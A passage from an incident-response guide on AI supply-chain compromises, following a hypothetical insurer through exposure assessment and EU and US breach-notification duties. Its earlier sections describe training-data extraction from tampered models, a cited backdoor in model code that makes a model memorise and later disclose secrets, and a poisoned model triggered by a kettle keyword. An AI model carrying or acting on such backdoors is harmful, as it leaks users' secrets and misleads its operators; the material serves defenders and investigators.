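It is difficult to test whether a tampered model leaks its training data. When Zhang and colleagues asked one tampered model in plain English for its training questions, they recovered 6.2 per cent, against 4.6 per cent from a clean model. Using the attacker's own instruction, which contained nonsense words, they recovered 35.9 per cent. Training for longer made the theft easier. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide individual examples, reduced the leak but often made the model much less useful.

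The log may reveal more than the model. The researchers requested 2,000 answers for each starting word, so 50 words would take 100,000 requests, which is most of a normal day's traffic at the insurer. An investigator can search for one instruction that recurs thousands of times with a single word changed. But a patient attacker could spread the requests over months. The assistant is also open only to staff, so an outsider would first need to gain access, for example with a key stolen from the gateway.

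Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, hid the attack in the code that comes with some models. While the victim trains the model, the code does the following:

1. It searches the training data for patterns typical of secrets, such as API keys.
2. It gives each secret a number and makes the model memorise the two together.
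3. It adds this extra training without adding anything to the error figure that the victim sees.

After training, the attacker asks the model for secret number one, number two and so on. Each answer includes a check code computed from the secret, so the attacker can tell a real secret from one the model made up. When the victim trained only a small adapter, the common method that needs the least computing power, the attack recovered over 98 per cent of the secrets exactly. It needs no internet connection during training, so blocking outbound traffic would not have stopped it. It works only if the victim runs the code supplied with the model, which nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require.

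Adapter training gives some protection against other versions of the attack. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes an attack on federated fine-tuning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. The attack works even if the victims use adapters for most of the model, but they must train the layer that memorises the data without one.

If the insurer can't verify its base model, it should treat the 4,000 fine-tuning examples as possibly exposed for as long as outsiders could query the assistant or obtain its weights. If the model's digests match the developer's, only the developer could have planted an attack that exposes those examples. A model with tools can also leak secrets without being told to, as Haryati and Zychlinski showed, and an investigator would look for such leaks in network records.

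### The exposure record

The insurer needs one record that lists every item and how sure the insurer is that it was exposed. Three labels are enough if each has a fixed standard of evidence.

An item is *exposed* if there is positive evidence that the attacker had a way to reach it. A request meets this test if its timestamp falls between the recorded start and stop of a container with the malicious digest. Stored data meets it if a stolen credential gave access to the store while the data was there.

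An item is *possibly exposed* if a way to reach it may have existed and the surviving records can't confirm or rule that out. Items with missing logs get this label. The insurer should take the same inexpensive precautions for possibly exposed items as for exposed ones.

An item is *excluded* only if there is positive evidence that the attacker had no way to reach it. A search that finds nothing is not enough. Comet gathered good evidence of this kind after the March attack. It scanned every Python environment on its developers' machines, found no LiteLLM version newer than 1.82.4, and confirmed that its production services ran pinned images and installed nothing at start-up. But the scan couldn't find environments that had already been deleted. Comet also rotated its build credentials within hours, without waiting for the results.

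The insurer's record for October might begin like this:

| Item | Reading | Alteration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102,500 requests and answers from 12:30 to 09:00 | Exposed | Exposed | The orchestrator's record of the image digest and the start and stop times |
| 3.6 million stored pairs | Exposed | Exposed | The password was in the gateway's environment, worked until 11:00 and allowed editing |
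| Answers as staff received them before 12:30 | Exposed, through the stored copies | Excluded | The previous image's digest matches a release that somebody compared with clean source code |
| 4,000 fine-tuning examples | Possibly exposed | Excluded | Nobody can verify the base model, but the file matches a digest recorded before the attack and stored elsewhere |
| Files on a data scientist's laptop | Possibly exposed | Possibly exposed | Someone deleted a Python environment before the scan |
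| Requests from a branch office with its own gateway and database | Excluded | Excluded | Its gateway ran a pinned, clean image, and no stolen credential opened its systems |

Each entry should carry a date, the name of the person who decided it, and the version of any advisory it relied on. The insurer should keep superseded entries, as LiteLLM did with its first account of the October attack. Reporting deadlines may require the insurer to act on the record before the audit is complete, and it may later have to explain what it knew at the time.

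## Whom to notify, when and with what evidence

The first reports are due before the exposure record is complete. Most reporting deadlines run from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident or decides that it is serious, so the record should also state when somebody reached that conclusion and on what evidence.

Whether an organisation has to report a supply-chain compromise depends on what the compromise did and on whether the organisation developed a model, used one or sold software. None of the main laws treats supply-chain compromise as a separate category.

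| Law | Who reports | What they report | First deadline | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Whoever decides how the personal data is used | A personal-data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | Missing facts, in stages |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software sold in the EU | An actively exploited flaw or a severe incident | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours, then a final report |
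| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware, or 10 or 2 in the gravest cases | A complete report, if the first was incomplete |
| NIS2 | Operators in listed sectors | A significant incident | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours, then a month |
| US securities rule | Listed companies | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding it is material | An amendment, if facts were missing |
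| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None fixed |

### Personal data

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is the notification law most likely to apply to an operator. It defines a personal-data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. A malicious gateway that could read customers' questions fits this definition. The duty to notify falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how the data is used. A company that only hosts the assistant for the insurer must tell the insurer without undue delay. The developer of the base model, who never sees the data, has no duty here.

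EU data protection authorities treat a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The insurer is probably aware in this sense once it finds the malicious image's digest in its own gateway's records, but reading an advisory is not enough. The notice should describe the breach, its likely consequences and the remedy, with approximate numbers of people and records. The insurer can't use its count of requests as the number of people, because one customer may appear in twenty conversations. If the risk to people is high, the insurer must also tell them, unless the thief could not read the data, for instance because the insurer had encrypted its logs with a key kept offline.

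The European Commission has proposed relaxing these rules in its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to several laws. Conventus Law explains that organisations would have to notify authorities only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, within 96 hours, through a single entry point that also serves other laws. The EU's data protection authorities supported the longer deadline and higher threshold in February 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. But White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that only the part on AI has become law, while the GDPR and NIS2 amendments are still under negotiation. A runbook should keep the 72-hour deadline until that changes.

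### Software makers

The reporting duties of the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, forty days before LiteLLM's October release. They apply to manufacturers, including those of products already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a fix is available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month.

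The act counts an incident as severe if it can introduce malicious code into a product or its users' systems, as the October release did. LiteLLM sells an enterprise edition, so it would probably count as a manufacturer if it supplies EU customers. Its staff learned of the attack shortly before 13:00 UTC on 21 October, so an early warning would have been due by about 13:00 the next day. The reporting duty generally does not cover an unpaid volunteer who publishes a library, or the insurer, which built its assistant for its own staff and does not sell it.

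Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, points out that the reporting deadline can start running from a customer complaint or a press report, not only from the manufacturer's own investigation. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for past incidents, but the duty to report continues after support for a product ends.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act puts the main duty on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The insurer is both provider and deployer (user) of its assistant. An incident is serious, even without a leak or an attacker, if a high-risk system's malfunction leads directly or indirectly to one of the four outcomes Freshfields lists: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental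 rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page gives providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if somebody has died, and two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. They must report sooner if they have already established a likely causal link, and they may send an incomplete report first. They must also tell the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining a suspect model without keeping the old weights could break that rule. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's 2025 draft guidance gives a deployer that finds a serious incident 24 hours to tell the provider.

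For now these duties apply to few systems, if any. National Law Review reports that the AI part of the omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so a cautious provider might start reporting before then. The insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk, since the act's list covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, not claims for burst pipes. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

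### Sector, stock market and frontier rules

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, takes effect through national laws and covers sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the operator, or considerable damage to others. The compromise of a supplier's component can qualify. Insurers mostly come instead under DORA, a parallel law for finance, which requires them to send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

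The US securities regulator's 2023 rule applies to listed companies, whatever their role in the AI supply chain. A company must disclose a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and may not unreasonably delay that decision. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so a compromised library or hosted model can trigger it.

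California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report theft of or tampering with such a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. They must also report other incidents, including harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that injures somebody. A company that fine-tunes a small open-weight model, as the insurer did, has no duty under the law.

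### Wrong answers without a leak

Suppose the insurer's poisoned model recommended payment on every claim that mentioned a green enamel kettle, but revealed no data. The main victim would be the insurer itself, and it could argue under the GDPR that nobody accessed or altered personal data, because the model only wrote new, mistaken recommendations. That argument would be weaker if the system had copied wrongful refusals into customers' files, because an authority could call this alteration and the customers would have been harmed.

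The AI Act's definition fits wrong answers better. If a poisoned pricing model charged disabled people more for health insurance, the provider might have to report a breach of fundamental rights once the postponed rules apply. The kettle model is not covered because it is not high-risk. DORA might still apply, since its criteria for a major incident include losses above €100,000 and damage to data integrity. If the same poisoning affected a retailer's assistant, it might not have to be reported to anyone.

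### A memory leak with no sign of exploitation

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a maker to report a flaw only if somebody has exploited it. ScanDog's *What Changes in 2026 and 2027 under the Cyber Resilience Act?* describes the test as reliable evidence that a malicious actor used the flaw without the system owner's permission. If a flaw let strangers read a server's memory for 69 days but nobody knows whether they did, the maker does not have to report the flaw itself until such evidence emerges.

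The GDPR gives a similar result, since a flaw is not yet a breach. The insurer may rotate a password on the presumption of a breach, because doing so takes little effort, and still lack the reasonable certainty that would start the 72-hour period for notification. It should write down why it did not report and which records were missing. A single log entry showing that a stranger copied the memory would start the 72-hour period.

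Requiring operators to report only the intrusions they find rewards poor logging, at least at first, because an operator without complete records may miss an intrusion that it would otherwise have to report. The GDPR separately requires adequate security, so an authority that learns of the flaw later can still ask why the operator could not tell whether an intrusion had occurred.

### What LiteLLM and Hugging Face told their users

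LiteLLM posted about the malicious release on the day of the attack and updated the post until 20:30 UTC, less than eight hours after its staff learned of the release. The post listed the affected version, the times it was available, files to look for and clean-up instructions. It also included a theory of how the attacker got in, which turned out to be wrong.

At 21:50 UTC on 23 October, LiteLLM added a note to its first post saying that some of the statements in it had been inaccurate or incomplete. It left the original wording in place as a record of the investigation and linked to a new post, which it called the canonical account. Operators can therefore see what the advice was when they acted. But someone who finds the first post through a search engine can read the old theory and miss the note.

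The correction changed the explanation of the break-in, but users still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. The first post's claim that all previous versions were safe was riskier, because users would act on it at once and LiteLLM did not yet know how long the attacker had had access.

Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, three days after the intruder's campaign ended. The company said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that it was still assessing whether partner or customer data was affected. It promised to contact affected parties directly, and had brought in outside investigators and told the police. The notice gave no exact dates for the intrusion, so users who followed its advice to review their account activity had to guess how far back to look. A blog post also reaches only those who happen to see it, and one commenter asked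 how to receive notices of future incidents.

### Early notice or accurate notice

LiteLLM had more reason than Hugging Face to notify users quickly. Its users were still running the malware, and the attacker was testing stolen cloud keys within hours, so an accurate explanation two days later would have come too late for those keys. Hugging Face had already removed its intruder, so it did less harm by waiting a few days to establish what was known and what was not, except to anyone whose token had leaked.

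Delaying disclosure is easier to justify when a flaw has no fix yet, or when few users have installed the fix. LiteLLM now delays publishing its most severe flaws until users of its private registry have had time to upgrade, which leaves everyone else unknowingly vulnerable in the meantime. Delaying notice of a malicious release doesn't protect users, because the attacker already knows about it.

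Early notice can also do damage. If the insurer tells every customer that their data was stolen and later finds that almost none of it left its systems, it will have frightened them needlessly, and some will ignore the next warning. An authority can simply file a correction. The insurer should therefore warn technical partners within hours and authorities as soon as it has the basic facts. Customers can wait a few days for a more precise letter, unless they need to act urgently to protect themselves. Each notice should separate established facts from suspicions and give the time of the next update.

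### The insurer's timetable

Suppose the insurer is an American company listed in New York, and its Irish subsidiary runs the assistant. On Thursday 22 October the engineer reads LiteLLM's advisory and, at 08:40 UTC, finds the malicious image's digest in the gateway's records.

| Time (UTC) | Step | Evidence at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Thu 22 Oct, 08:40 | The security lead records the time of awareness | The bad image has processed customers' questions |
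| 09:30 | The insurer tells the outside model provider that its key is stolen | The key was in the gateway's environment |
| 11:00 | Managers classify the incident as major under DORA | A stolen password opened the stored conversations |
| 15:00 at the latest | First DORA notice to the Central Bank of Ireland | Start and stop times, services affected |
| Fri 23 Oct, 16:00 | GDPR notice to Ireland's Data Protection Commission | 102,500 requests and about 3.7 million stored pairs exposed, theft unproven |
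| Sun 25 Oct, 08:40 | GDPR deadline | |
| Sun 25 Oct, 15:00 | Second DORA report, 72 hours after a first notice sent at 15:00 | Firewall records, first results of the audit |
| Mon 26 Oct | Directors decide whether the incident is material | Likely cost and number of customers |
| Tue 27 Oct | Letters to customers, if the risk to them is high | Whose claims were in the database |
| Fri 30 Oct | US filing deadline, if Monday's answer was yes | Nature, scope, timing and likely impact |
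| Wed 25 Nov | Final DORA report | Cause, full cost, completed repairs |

The 72 hours include the weekend. Irish clocks also go back an hour that Sunday, so the period that starts at 09:40 on Thursday in Dublin ends at 08:40 on Sunday, and someone who files at 09:40 would be an hour late. Filing on Friday avoids both problems. If the directors hesitate on Monday because they lack a cost estimate, they should write down what they are waiting for, because a regulator may later ask why the American notification period had not started.

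The insurer owes no report under the Cyber Resilience Act, SB 53 or, in all likelihood, the AI Act.

### Upstream and downstream

An operator that finds a compromised component nobody has announced should tell the maintainers and the registry separately. Integrity360 reports that on 24 March attackers flooded the public report about LiteLLM with spam and used a hijacked maintainer account to close it as "not planned". A report sent only to the maintainers could have reached the attackers. The registry can stop downloads without the maintainers' help.

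A useful report gives the file's name and digest, where and when the operator downloaded it, and what it did. It should leave out customers' data and working credentials. The operator should report a newly found flaw privately to the maintainers, because a public report would alert attackers before a fix exists. For a tampered model, the operator should contact both the developer and the registry. If the contractor's examples look poisoned, the insurer should secure its copies before telling the contractor, and should contact the contractor's management instead of the person who wrote the examples.

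Public warnings can lose details as people pass them on. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, alerted a widely read security mailing list about 28 hours after the first malicious upload in March. The subject line named only that version, so someone who had installed 1.82.8, the more dangerous of the two, and read no further might have felt safe. The message did link to the full advisories.

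The insurer should warn anyone who received a model derived from its own, because nobody else will. If it had given a smaller insurer a compressed copy of the poisoned assistant, for example, no public advisory would list that copy's digest. The insurer should send the smaller company the copy's digest, the dates of the poisoned training runs and the known trigger, and tell it to stop using the model. The notice should also say that there may be other triggers, and ask the company to send the same warning to anyone it gave the model to. The insurer can send this notice as soon as the engineer has confirmed the kettle trigger, long before she has found the poisoned records.
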